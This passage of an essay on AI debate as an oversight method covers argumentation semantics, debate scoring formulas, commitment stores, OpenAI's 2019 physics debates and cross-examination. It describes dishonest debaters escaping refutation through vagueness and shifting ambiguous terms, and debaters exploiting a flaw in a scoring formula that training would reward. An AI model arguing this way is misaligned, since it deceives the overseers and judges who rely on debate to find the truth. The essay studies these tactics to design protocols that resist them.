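| B | The car is not safe, since newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause | C |
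| C | Those reports prove nothing, since newspapers are unreliable on technical matters | none |
| D | The car is not safe, since its maximum speed is very high | E |
| E | The maximum speed is not high, since the brochure gives a low figure | F |
| F | The maximum speed is high, since a magazine measured it | E |

### Computing what to accept

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. It defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.

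To find the grounded extension, start with the empty set and repeatedly collect everything that the current set defends:

S₀ = ∅, Sₖ₊₁ = {a : Sₖ defends a}, until Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ.

The empty set defends only the arguments that have no attackers, so S₁ = {C}. C defeats B, but A still has the attacker D, which C does not attack. So S₂ is also {C}, and the process stops. C is in the grounded extension, and B is out because an accepted argument attacks it. The other four are undecided because the brochure and the magazine contradict each other and nothing breaks the tie. Because E is undecided, so is D, and because D is undecided, so is A, Paul's original argument.

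Now suppose Paul adds G, that the magazine tested a different model of car. G attacks F and nothing attacks G. The stages become:

- S₁ = {C, G}
- S₂ = {C, E, G}
- S₃ = {A, C, E, G}

Paul's claim now stands because of an argument four attacks away from it. If the graph contained only the original arguments A to D, nothing would attack C or D, and A would be out, which matches Paul's decision to retract.

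A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. The graph without G has two, {A, C, E} and {C, D, F}, one for someone who trusts the brochure and one for someone who trusts the magazine. The grounded extension leaves this conflict unresolved, which suits a supervisor who doesn't want to endorse a claim that holds up only if the conflict is resolved one way. But a debate judge has to name a winner even when the claim is undecided, so the rules need a burden of persuasion.

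The calculation takes little computing time. Every round except the last adds at least one argument, so a graph of n arguments needs at most n + 1 rounds. A judge who had the whole graph would not need debaters. Debate is useful because nobody has the graph in advance and someone has to decide whether each alleged attack is real.

### A game for the grounded extension

Two players can establish that an argument is in the grounded extension without drawing the whole graph. The proponent opens with that argument. The players then take turns attacking the argument the other has just made, and a player who has no move loses. Only the opponent may repeat an argument within a line of dispute. An argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when its proponent has a winning strategy, meaning a plan that wins however the opponent attacks.

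With G available, Paul has such a plan for A. If Olga plays B, he plays C and she has no reply. If she plays D, he plays E, she has to play F, and he wins with G.

Without G, Paul's only answer to F is E, which he has already used. If the rules let him repeat it, Olga could repeat F, and the exchange would run forever. Jha, Belardinelli and Toni (2019), in *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory*, express the difference as a condition on strategies. A grounded winning strategy has a reply to every opposing argument and makes every dispute finite. An admissible winning strategy may lead to endless disputes, provided that no argument appears on both sides. The ban on repetition separates claims whose defence ends in an unattacked argument from claims that can be defended only by repeating arguments.

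The proponent can still win under the ban whenever the claim is grounded. If an argument enters at stage k, members of Sₖ₋₁ attack all its attackers, so the proponent can always reply with an argument from an earlier stage than the one it defends, and never has to repeat an argument. If the ban applied to the opponent instead, Paul could win a dispute about E by repeating E after Olga had used up F.

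Caminada and Podlaszewski prove in *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue* that an argument belongs to the grounded extension if and only if the proponent can persuade a maximally sceptical opponent.

Only a winning strategy proves the claim, so a single win may prove nothing. In the graph without G, Olga might carelessly attack with B instead of D. Paul would then play C and win, although A is undecided. The 2018 debate game likewise depends on both sides choosing their strongest replies. Checking the full strategy instead can take a lot of time or space. *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* does not cover tree-based games of this kind in detail because the time or space they need could grow exponentially.

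### Strengths in place of acceptance

In Dung's framework, one unanswered attack is enough to defeat an argument, however many good reasons support it. Gradual semantics replace the verdict with a number between 0 and 1, and many of them count support as well as attack. One of these is QuAD (quantitative argumentation debate). *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) sets out its formula and applies it to a small debate.

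Each argument a has a starting weight θ(a) and a final strength σ(a). Multiplying over all attackers b and all supporters c, define

vₐ = θ(a) × ∏(1 − σ(b)) and vₛ = 1 − (1 − θ(a)) × ∏(1 − σ(c)).

The strength σ(a) is vₐ if the argument has only attackers, vₛ if it has only supporters, the average of the two if it has both, and θ(a) if it has neither. The graph must contain no cycles, so that the strengths can be calculated in order, starting with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters.

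The example debate has eight arguments about random breath tests for drivers, each with a starting weight of 0.5. Argument 1 is that the tests deter drunk driving. Arguments 2, 5 and 7 support it, and argument 3 attacks it. Argument 4 supports argument 3, argument 6 attacks argument 5, and argument 8 attacks argument 7.

- Arguments 2, 4, 6 and 8 keep their weight of 0.5.
- Argument 3 rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.
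- Arguments 5 and 7 fall to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- For argument 1, vₐ = 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and vₛ = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.859. Their average is about 0.492.

Argument 1 ends almost where it started. In Dung's framework, which counts only attacks, argument 1 would be out because nothing attacks argument 3.

A debater could exploit a flaw in the averaging step. With its three supporters and no attacker, argument 1 would have a strength of 0.859. Adding an objection of strength zero should not change this, but it switches the formula to the average, with vₐ = 0.5, and the strength drops to 0.680. A later variant, DF-QuAD, avoids this by comparing attack and support before adjusting the starting weight θ. It computes g = ∏(1 − σ(b)) − ∏(1 − σ(c)), then raises θ by (1 − θ)g if g is positive and lowers it by θ|g| if g is negative. A zero-strength objection then leaves argument 1 at 0.859.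 Designers who score debates by formula have to check for such flaws, because training will reward debaters for finding them.

### When the winner is the side the arguments support

A protocol's rules can determine who is winning without a judge. In Prakken's 2005 systems, every move after the first must attack or surrender to one earlier move by the other side. Challenges and counterarguments are attacks, while concessions and retractions are surrenders. The opening move or an attack counts as *in* if the other side has surrendered to it or if all the attacks on it are *out*, and otherwise it is out. The proponent is winning whenever the opening move is in. For example, Paul is winning when he claims that his car is safe, losing when Olga asks why, and winning again when he gives the airbag as a reason.

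Prakken proves that this running score agrees with the underlying logic under certain conditions. Call an argument defended if none of its premises faces an unanswered challenge and the speaker has retracted no part of it in reply to one. Then the proponent is winning if and only if the premises of the defended arguments place some argument for the claim in the grounded extension, provided that:

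- the dialogue is finite;
- neither side has surrendered to any move, since a player can lose by conceding something needlessly;
- the dialogue is logically completed, meaning that the players have made every counterargument that they could build from the premises already put forward.

Logical completion is the demanding condition. Suppose Paul argues that his car is cheap to run because it is a diesel. Olga objects that repairs are expensive, and Paul answers that his garage in the city centre is cheap. Both accept that diesels pay a heavy charge to enter the centre. Combined with this charge, Paul's own premises that his car is a diesel and his garage is in the centre support an argument against him, but Olga does not notice it. Paul is winning, although the statements made in the debate do not support his claim. An AI debate with a fixed number of turns may likewise end before the debaters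 reach logical completion.

Other rules affect whether they can reach it. If a protocol permits only one reply to each move, Olga could never use the charge against Paul's opening argument, because she has already answered that argument. Prakken prefers a relevance rule, under which a reply must be capable of changing who is winning. The equivalence still holds under that rule, but the rule may block some of the moves needed for completion.

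Requiring each player's commitments to be consistent can also prevent a player from winning a case that the defended statements support. In Prakken's example, the proponent gives one reason for a premise and later replaces it with another. His only good reply to a new objection requires denying the first reason, but he is still committed to it, and the relevance rule prevents him from retracting it.

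Fan and Toni (2014), in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, prove a related result for dialogues in which two agents build the arguments together. The agents put forward rules, assumptions and statements of what would contradict an assumption. Pooling everything they have put forward yields an argument graph. The claim is in its grounded extension if the dialogue passes three tests:

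- the agents have reused every statement wherever the protocol allows it to bear on the dispute;
- the side defending the claim has answered every completed attack;
- that side does not rely on any assumption that it also attacks.

This version of the theorem covers dialogues that follow a single line of defence. Fan and Toni extend it to dialogues that explore several lines, only one of which has to pass the tests. Unlike Prakken's equivalence, the result holds in only one direction. Passing the tests guarantees that the claim is grounded, but failing them does not rule that out.

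### Correct relative to what was said

Fan and Toni illustrate their system with two jurors from the film *Twelve Angry Men*. The jurors assume that the boy is innocent unless the trial has proved him guilty, and two witnesses have testified against him. The jurors dismiss the first witness's testimony because the second witness contradicts it, and they dismiss the second's because that witness has poor eyesight. The claim that the boy is innocent is in the grounded extension, and the dialogue passes all the tests.

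Neither juror objects that a witness with poor eyesight is a weak basis for dismissing anyone else, though a careful listener might. The jurors also state the grounds for dismissing the first witness as a rule and a fact, without an assumption, and only assumptions can be attacked in this system. The theorem still certifies the conclusion because it concerns only the graph that the jurors built.

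The same limit applies to Prakken's theorem. Both results guarantee that the outcome follows from the statements made, but the truth may depend on something nobody mentioned. If neither juror had brought up the second witness's eyesight, that testimony would have stood and the claim of innocence would have failed. Fan and Toni state that their completeness test does not make agents disclose all their relevant information, and that agents may invent rules. Black and Hunter's exhaustive strategy solved this problem in their system, but neither theorem requires the players to follow such a strategy.

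### Do language models judge arguments this way?

A judge who reads a transcript has no graph and must infer the attacks from the text. Sanayei and colleagues tested whether language models could do this well enough to reproduce the QuAD ranking. They used three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments, and 19 debates from online collections of arguments for and against proposals, averaging 13 arguments each. Annotators had already marked the attacks and supports, but the models saw only the arguments, in their original order, and had to rank them from strongest to weakest.

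The table shows the average rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. A value of 1 means the same ranking as QuAD and 0 means no relation.

| Instructions | Online debates | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Three examples with answers | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, three worked examples | 0.46 | 0.35 |

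The models did worse on longer debates. With the best instructions, the correlation was 0.43 on the 11-argument act and about 0.3 on the two longer ones. The models also relied on the order of the conversation. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments without changing the graph, Llama's correlation under the best instructions fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play.

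The models' failure to identify the attacks explains part of the gap. The researchers asked the models to write out the graph and scored it by F1, which combines the share of proposed links that were right with the share of real links that the models found. On the online debates, F1 rose from 0.31 without examples to 0.71 with three examples, and the rankings also improved.

These 2024 models are far behind current ones, so the absolute numbers have little bearing on what a judge could do now. Using QuAD as the standard is also debatable, because it gave every argument the same starting weight, while the instructions asked the models to consider logical strength as well as attack and support. A model that marked down a badly reasoned argument would have followed its instructions but scored lower.

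### Letting a formula decide

Alternatively, a model can build the graph and a formula can do the calculation. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested several such methods on 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six collections of real debates. The questions include whether a reply changed a forum user's mind, which side of a public debate gained more audience support, and whether the petitioner won at the US Supreme Court.

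In their own method, Qnt-Arg, a language model writes arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate, then rates the arguments and the links between them. A second model, which outputs only a probability for each possible answer, sets the claim's starting weight. A version of DF-QuAD with weighted links then computes the claim's final strength, and the method answers yes if that strength is at least 0.5. The results below are for graphs with two layers of arguments.

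| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Language model answers directly | 74.4 |
| Probability model answers directly | 77.0 |
| ArgLLM, an earlier method that uses a formula | 64.6 |
| Language model reads the finished Qnt-Arg graph and decides | 75.1 |
| Qnt-Arg with a neutral starting weight of 0.5 | 74.8 |
| Qnt-Arg | 78.4 |

The formula scored more than three points higher than a language model that read the same graph. But most of Qnt-Arg's accuracy came from the probability model's initial guess, which the graph improved by 1.4 points, or about 31 questions. The graph helped when that guess was uncertain. When the probability model was at least 80 per cent confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. These tasks also measure how well a method predicts which side prevailed in a debate, and that side may be wrong.

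Fact-checking is closer to the purpose of AI debate because the questions have right answers. Han and colleagues treated each retrieved passage as an argument. When two passages conflicted, the one with the higher credibility score attacked the other. They computed the grounded extension, then gave it to a language model along with the scores and all the passages, and the model gave the final answer. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. The headline of one report said it had, but the body attributed the hole to violent vomiting. The model answered yes when it had only the passages, but correctly answered no when it also had the scores and the grounded extension.

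Such cases were uncommon. With ten passages per question, the grounded extension included every passage in 73 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the collection, so it didn't help the model choose between them. Han and colleagues therefore used the graph only when it excluded something. This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 points over the same model given only the passages. ArgRAG, an earlier method in which a formula determines the answer, scored below that baseline in all six comparisons, by as much as 16 points.

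Han and colleagues also varied the final model's input on the collection built around conflicting sources. The model was right 78.2 per cent of the time with the passages alone, 76.7 per cent with the list of accepted passages added, and 80.3 per cent with both the list and the credibility scores added. The list seems to have helped only when the input also showed why one passage had prevailed over another.

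## Commitment stores and what debaters can be held to

Calculations on an argument graph assume that each argument stays the same while others attack it. In a free-text debate, a debater can deny having made a claim, drop it without notice or insist that it meant something else. Formal dialogue systems limit such shifts with commitment stores, which Hamblin introduced in 1970. The 2018 debate game holds debaters only to their opening answers. When researchers at OpenAI ran debates between people in 2019, dishonest debaters often escaped refutation by staying vague, and the researchers looked for a new way to make them commit to specific claims.

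### Commitment and belief

A commitment store records a speaker's public position, and Prakken assumes no connection between it and the speaker's beliefs. A defendant who knows he is guilty can commit himself to the claim that he is innocent, and the same rules apply to him as to an innocent defendant. This suits an overseer who can read a debate's transcript but cannot observe what the debaters believe.

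If C is the speaker's store before a move, the usual rules change it as follows.

| Move | Speaker's store after the move |
|---|---|
| claim p | C ∪ {p} |
| why p | C |
| concede p | C ∪ {p} |
| retract p | C − {p} |
| p since S | C ∪ S, plus further propositions in some systems |

Systems differ mainly over the last rule. Prakken's own system also adds the conclusion p, while Walton and Krabbe's adds the conditional "if S, then p".

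When Paul retracts his claim that his car is safe, he removes only that claim. He remains committed to the claims that the car has an airbag, that the newspaper reports exist and that newspapers are unreliable. Olga ends up committed to the claims that the car has an airbag, that the reports exist, that the car's maximum speed is high and that the car is not safe. Both commitment stores contain the airbag claim, although Paul and Olga never agreed on what it proved.

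A protocol can require the commitments in each speaker's store to be consistent, or let the other side use them as premises, as Black and Hunter's agents did. It can also require speakers to defend their commitments when asked, or use them to decide the winner, as in pure persuasion.

Some designers have tried to regulate beliefs as well. In systems from researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool, a "confident" agent may assert anything for which it can construct an argument. A "careful" agent may do so only if it cannot construct a stronger counterargument. A "thoughtful" agent needs an argument that belongs to the grounded extension of what it knows. An observer can't check compliance with these rules from the transcript, as is also true of Black and Hunter's exhaustive strategy.

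### Three ways to bind a speaker

In the system that the philosopher Jim Mackenzie published in 1979, a claim commits the hearer as well as the speaker, and the hearer can avoid the commitment only by challenging the claim. If Wilma offers q as a reason for p, both she and the hearer, Bob, also become committed to "if q, then p". The system also records challenges. Once Bob has asked why p, Wilma may not claim p again while he stands by the challenge, so she cannot support p with q and then q with p.

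Mackenzie also lets one side demand that the other resolve an inconsistency. If a speaker's commitments immediately contradict each other, the speaker must retract one. If a speaker challenges p while holding commitments that immediately imply p, the speaker must either retract one of those commitments or claim p. The word "immediately" allows for speakers' limited reasoning. For example, the commitments p, "if p, then q" and "if q, then r" immediately imply q but not r. To hold a speaker to r, a questioner must first get the speaker to commit to q.

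A rule that treats silence as consent would suit AI debate badly. Under a tight length limit, a debater could make more claims than its opponent had room to challenge, and the opponent would be committed to the rest. Irving and colleagues want a debater to be able to win by refuting a single point, which means leaving other points unanswered.

Walton and Krabbe (1995) separate assertions from concessions. A speaker must defend an assertion when the other side challenges it, but not a concession. Prakken gives an example in which one player, White, concedes j and then uses it as a premise in an argument for White's own thesis, a. White is obliged to defend j only after using it as a premise. The other player, Black, has also asserted j, and would have to retract it before challenging it.

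White argues that f and j together imply a. Black grants the implication but is already committed to both f and j, so Black must either concede a or retract a commitment. Black retracts f. A debater can grant a point for the sake of argument without having to prove it, but the concession can still count against the debater later.

The rest of their system is strict: each turn must answer everything in the other side's previous turn, including unstated premises, and the logic is purely deductive. Olga could not argue her case under these rules. Paul's argument from the airbag has the unstated premise that a car with an airbag is safe. If Olga concedes both the airbag and this premise, she has to concede that the car is safe. If she challenges the premise, Paul has to argue for it. She cannot say that an airbag usually makes a car safe but that this car is an exception.

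Prakken's framework allows for exceptions, so Olga can concede that there is an airbag and still rebut the conclusion. *Final review and report on formal argumentation system* (Amgoud, Bodenstaff and colleagues, 2006) sets out the framework in full. In its most liberal version, commitments don't affect which moves are legal. Instead, the protocol forbids speakers to take back a surrender. Once Olga has conceded the airbag, she may not reply to the same argument by asking why Paul thinks there is one or by arguing that there isn't, but she may still attack any other premise.

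| | Mackenzie | Walton and Krabbe | Prakken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a claim commits | The speaker, and the hearer until the hearer challenges it | The speaker | The speaker |
| What a speaker must defend | Challenged claims | Challenged assertions, but not concessions | Challenged claims and premises |
| Inconsistent commitments | Legal until the other side demands a resolution | Legal until the other side demands a resolution | Legal in the liberal version; a stricter one forbids them |
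| Retraction | At almost any time | Only if the speaker's other commitments do not still imply the proposition | Only in reply to a challenge |

### Free and barred retraction

If debaters can retract claims without penalty, they can easily evade objections. A debater can rely on a false premise until the opponent challenges it, then withdraw it and put forward another. Each false premise uses up some of the opponent's limited turns, while the speaker loses very little.

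If the rules bar retraction, a debater that misreads a figure on its second turn has to defend the mistake for the rest of the debate, much as GPT-4o had to keep defending its answer to the puzzle about making 24. The judge then hears more false statements, some of them from the side with the right answer.

Irving and colleagues argue that a debater should not be allowed to change her main answer. If Alice says Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. They admit that this is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk, but their rule is for fully trained debaters that already use the best arguments available. The rule also helps keep debates short, because a single line of argument would settle very little if Alice could change her answer every time Bob refuted it.

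This reasoning is much weaker for premises. Debaters still in training make mistakes, and a wrong premise doesn't always mean a wrong answer. Prakken's running score offers a compromise. A speaker who retracts a premise loses the argument that relied on it but can still win with a different one.

Walton and Krabbe's rules also prevent a debater from retracting a claim while keeping commitments that imply it. If Paul says that his car is safe because it has an airbag, he is committed both to the claim that it has an airbag and to the conditional "if it has an airbag, it is safe". Together these imply that the car is safe, so to retract that conclusion he has to say which of the two he now rejects. Such a rule would help an overseer, because a debater that changed its mind would have to show where its argument had gone wrong.

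### Naming the answer in advance

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits gives some idea of how much it matters to bind a debater to its main answer. Irving and colleagues trained the judge to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels. The honest program and the dishonest program both saw the whole image, and they could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. Both picked their moves by searching possible continuations, with 10,000 trial runs per move.

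With precommitment, the liar named its false digit at the start, and the judge compared only the two digits claimed. The researchers played out all nine possible lies for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them worked. Without precommitment, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge's top choice among all ten was wrong. The table shows the honest program's win rate in per cent.

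| Pixels | Who moved first | Without precommitment | With precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest program | 51.0 | 83.8 |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| 4 | Average | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | Honest program | 67.4 | 87.4 |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| 6 | Average | 74.4 | 88.9 |

When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified 48.2 per cent of digits from four pixels and 59.4 per cent from six. Debate therefore helped even without precommitment, but precommitment raised accuracy by a further 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and 14.5 with six.

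Precommitment made the most difference when the liar moved second and had the last word. With four pixels, the honest program did 17.4 points better moving second than first if the liar was uncommitted, but only 2.9 points better if the liar was committed. This is likely because an uncommitted liar can wait to see which wrong digit the revealed pixels most resemble.

Some of the gain may come from the judging rule, because precommitment also cut the judge's options from ten digits to two. The judge could no longer pick a wrong digit that nobody had argued for. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of holding the liar to one digit. Commitment helps only if the honest side can show the evidence against the lie. Successful committed lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, probably because the programs could not reveal black pixels. If they could, an honest program could have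 refuted a false 8 by showing black where an 8 would have a stroke.

### The OpenAI physics debates

A lying debater that has named the digit 8 can't later claim to have meant something else, but one that has given an explanation in physics has far more room to reinterpret it. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, describe debates about physics that their team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for AI systems. They hoped to find rules that would let a non-expert get honest answers from experts. If no such rules worked for people, they expected that training AI systems through debate would be difficult too.

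One debater defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument could settle. The team had trouble with a question about slinky springs because videos showed what happened but none of the debaters could explain why.

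At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text for judges recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The team planned to compare the verdicts statistically with those of judges who saw no argument or only one explanation. The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

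The team then set a target for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Success would be obvious, whereas a small statistical edge over a baseline would have taken longer to measure and would not have shown that honesty had a systematic advantage.

Free-text debate failed because the honest debater could not keep attention on the flaw in the other side's case. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or complained that they were too vague to answer. In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater understood the question but asked what it meant and added a new one. Judges lost track of which objections debaters had answered. Dishonest debaters could also frame the problem misleadingly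 and then say only true things within that frame.

The team's eventual rules forced the debate to narrow:

1. Both debaters simultaneously support their side with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the conceding debater's argument.
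4. The next round is about one of the challenged objections and nothing else. To make the test harder, the dishonest debater chooses which.
5. When the debaters reach a fixed number of rounds or have no challenged objections left, the judge decides the last round, and its winner wins the whole debate.

Conceding an objection does not lose the debate, so a debater can correct a mistake without giving up. Because the moves are simultaneous, neither side can set the framework alone.

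### One phrase with two meanings

These rules exposed another weakness. As a debate narrows, the judge sees short statements without their context, which are often ambiguous. Suppose a dishonest debater argues for Y by claiming X and "if X, then Y". On one reading, X is true but does not imply Y, and on another, X implies Y but is false. When the honest debater challenges X, the dishonest one defends the first reading. When the honest debater challenges the inference, the dishonest one switches to the second.

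This happened in a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. This argument switches between two meanings of "the iceberg". The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water would spill only if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, which it does not. The honest debater can explain the switch, but a judge with little time and no background in physics did not reliably follow the explanation. The judge also cannot simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters working within 250 characters are ambiguous too.

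An ordinary commitment store would not have helped here. It would contain the sentence "its displacement increases", and the dishonest debater changed the meaning of that sentence without withdrawing it.

### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues responded by letting a debater question earlier copies of its opponent. Instead of making an argument, the debater picks an earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question about it of up to 200 characters. A copy of the opponent, restored to its state just after writing that text, replies within the same limit, so its answer can't depend on anything that happened later. The debater can put the question to separate copies, about ten times in all, and choose which answer to show the judge. The judge doesn't see the questioning, so it takes up none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes it.

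A language model can easily be copied by running the same model on the transcript up to the chosen point. The copy can't adjust its answer to suit a challenge that it hasn't seen. Courtroom cross-examination similarly draws out a witness's answers before she sees the challenge they will support. In Prakken's example, a witness says that a suspect was at home with her on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether she is a student, then whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and only then whether all students are away in summer. By that point she has committed herself to both premises. Prakken notes that his framework handles such exchanges poorly, because it requires each move to reply openly to an earlier one, while the prosecutor hides the purpose of the first questions. The systems of Mackenzie and of Walton and Krabbe can represent such exchanges, but only because they let speakers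 ask almost anything.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the method with a debate about prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater claims nine. The debate narrows to the range up to 10, where the dishonest debater claims five primes and the true number is four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To get five, the debater can say that there are three primes up to 5, which is true, and two "between 5 and 10". The second claim is true only if "between" includes 5, and in that case 5 is counted twice.

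| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in that range | Is the count of two right? | Does the range avoid overlapping with "up to 5"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 is included | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, both ranges count 5 |
| 5 is excluded | 7 | No | Yes |

Neither meaning supports the whole argument, but a debater that can switch between them can answer every challenge. Before choosing what to challenge, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the honest debater challenges the count of two. In the final round, the judge sees that answer beside the claim and only has to check that 7 is the only prime in the range. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have challenged the step from the two counts to the total. If different copies had given different definitions,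 the honest debater could have shown the judge both.

In this way, cross-examination extends the commitment store by holding a debater to what it would have said if asked at the time, as well as to what it wrote. A dishonest debater has to settle the details of its argument in advance or risk contradicting itself.

People can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer about an earlier statement can return the debate to that point. The opponent then commits to an answer, and the debate continues from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever. In another, each debater has a partner who waits outside the room. If Alice suspects Bob of adapting an answer to later events, Bob's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then tries to tell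 which answer is Bob's, and Alice wins the debate if the guess is right. The team had not tested this version. It has an obvious loophole, because a blind guess is right half the time, which gives a debater who expects to lose good reason to try one.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In the idealised setting of the 2018 theorem, Barnes and colleagues say cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. For a question n symbols long, such a proof could be about 2ⁿ symbols long, too long for any transcript. NEXP includes PSPACE, and complexity theorists generally believe it is larger.

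They explain the gain with the example of a computation that takes 2ⁿ steps on a machine with more memory than the judge could ever read. A dishonest debater makes a false claim about the machine's final state and describes its state halfway through. If the debater could state the full contents of the memory, at least one half of the run would contain an error, and the honest debater could challenge that half and repeat the process, as in the prime-counting debate. But the descriptions have to be short, and many different states fit each one.

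At first, the honest debater can work out which half to challenge by asking for a single bit. Only one halfway state follows from the start, and it differs in at least one bit from the one that would lead to the claimed finish. In later rounds, the start and finish of the disputed stretch are vague too. A huge number of halfway states may then fit the first half and a huge number the second, even if none fits both. No feasible number of questions in the open debate will reveal which half contains the error.

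With cross-examination, the honest debater can question copies of the opponent from the start of the debate, whose answers can't depend on which half later comes under attack. If the copies usually agree on each bit of memory at each step, the opponent has in effect committed itself to the entire run, and the honest debater can narrow the dispute to one faulty step. If the opponent stands by its original values for that step, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If it changes one of them, the honest debater quotes an early copy that contradicts it. The same method can hold a debater to a proof 2ⁿ symbols long, even though the judge reads only a few of them.

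The gain depends on the copies' ignorance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the term "cross-examination", but for their construction in which Bob points to a mistake in Alice's written-out computation. That construction involves no questioning of copies and does not expand the set of problems that debate can decide. They also prove that a debate can omit any round the judge could never consult, so 2 to the power ℓ rounds are enough if the judge reads at most ℓ bits.

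Like the PSPACE theorem, the NEXP result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also assumes that each debater can predict how the other's copies will answer. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which surveys such results, treats them as lower bounds, so the idealised method might do more.

### Ambiguity and instability

Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in several of their physics debates, but they give no success rates and do not say that they reached the 90 per cent target. Cross-examination also does not solve another problem they had found, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument too long or confusing for either side to find the flaw.

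Questioning can leave ambiguity in place, because a copy's answer is also short and its words may need defining in turn. The rules permit questions about earlier answers, but some concepts may take more text to pin down than the judge has time to read. Barnes and colleagues argue that cross-examination would work even then, but they describe their argument as hand-wavy. A copy can also refuse to commit, for example by saying that a claim is neither true nor false as stated. They hope this would backfire, because the honest debater could quote the refusal whenever the opponent later relied on the claim. But the judge would have to recognise the refusal as evasion, and sometimes a question really is badly framed.

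The right to choose among ten answers can also hurt honest debaters. If a copy gives a certain answer with probability p, the chance of getting it at least once in ten tries is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. A liar whose copies are evenly split between two definitions will almost certainly give both, but an honest debater whose copies slip up one time in ten will still give at least one bad answer in 65 per cent of sets of ten. Under the rules, judges had to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, so a single quoted slip could lose an honest debater the debate. Showing the judge all ten answers, or how often each occurred, would reduce this danger but give the judge more to read.

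Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no equilibrium. A debater wants its copies to agree, but it may also want them to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose if they play different moves and can't coordinate in secret. If a team always plays rock, the other team will learn to play paper, but if its members each choose at random, they will fail to match two times in three. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in finite games where each player can randomise over complete plans, but separated copies can't agree on a shared random plan.

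Training might then never settle, because debaters would keep changing strategy to exploit each other. The suspicion also conflicts with the team's main hope that honest play would beat every dishonest strategy more than half the time. If it did, two honest debaters would be in equilibrium, because neither could gain by starting to lie. So if the game has no equilibrium, honest play must lose to some dishonest strategy at least half the time. Barnes and colleagues did not test their suspicion by training models.

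Researchers have not yet combined cross-examination with the newer debate designs. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, lists this as an open problem for prover-estimator debate, a later protocol that dropped counterarguments. It asks for a version that restores counterarguments, and if possible cross-examination, without again allowing flawed arguments whose errors neither side can locate.

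## Burden of proof and what happens when nothing is settled

Cross-examination can establish what a debater meant, but a debate may still end with two cases of about equal strength. The judge then needs a rule about who loses. Courts always have one, because a judge must decide a case even when the matter is unclear. Linna and Linna explain in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) that the burden of proof determines who bears the consequences when evidence is missing or contradictory.

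Concluding that a claim is false because nobody has proved it is usually a fallacy, which philosophers call the argument from ignorance. *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (2010) cites the legal scholar Allen, who considers this argument legitimate in litigation because a court has to decide under uncertainty. A debate judge who must name a winner also has to decide under uncertainty.

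### Three burdens

Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, separate three burdens that lawyers often run together.

- The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses an issue if the decision-maker remains unconvinced at the end. The law assigns it, and it never moves.
- The *burden of production* requires a party to offer some evidence on an issue. The threshold is low: roughly, reasonable people could disagree about the issue after seeing the evidence. A party that offers less loses the issue at once. After a party has met this burden, it plays no further part.
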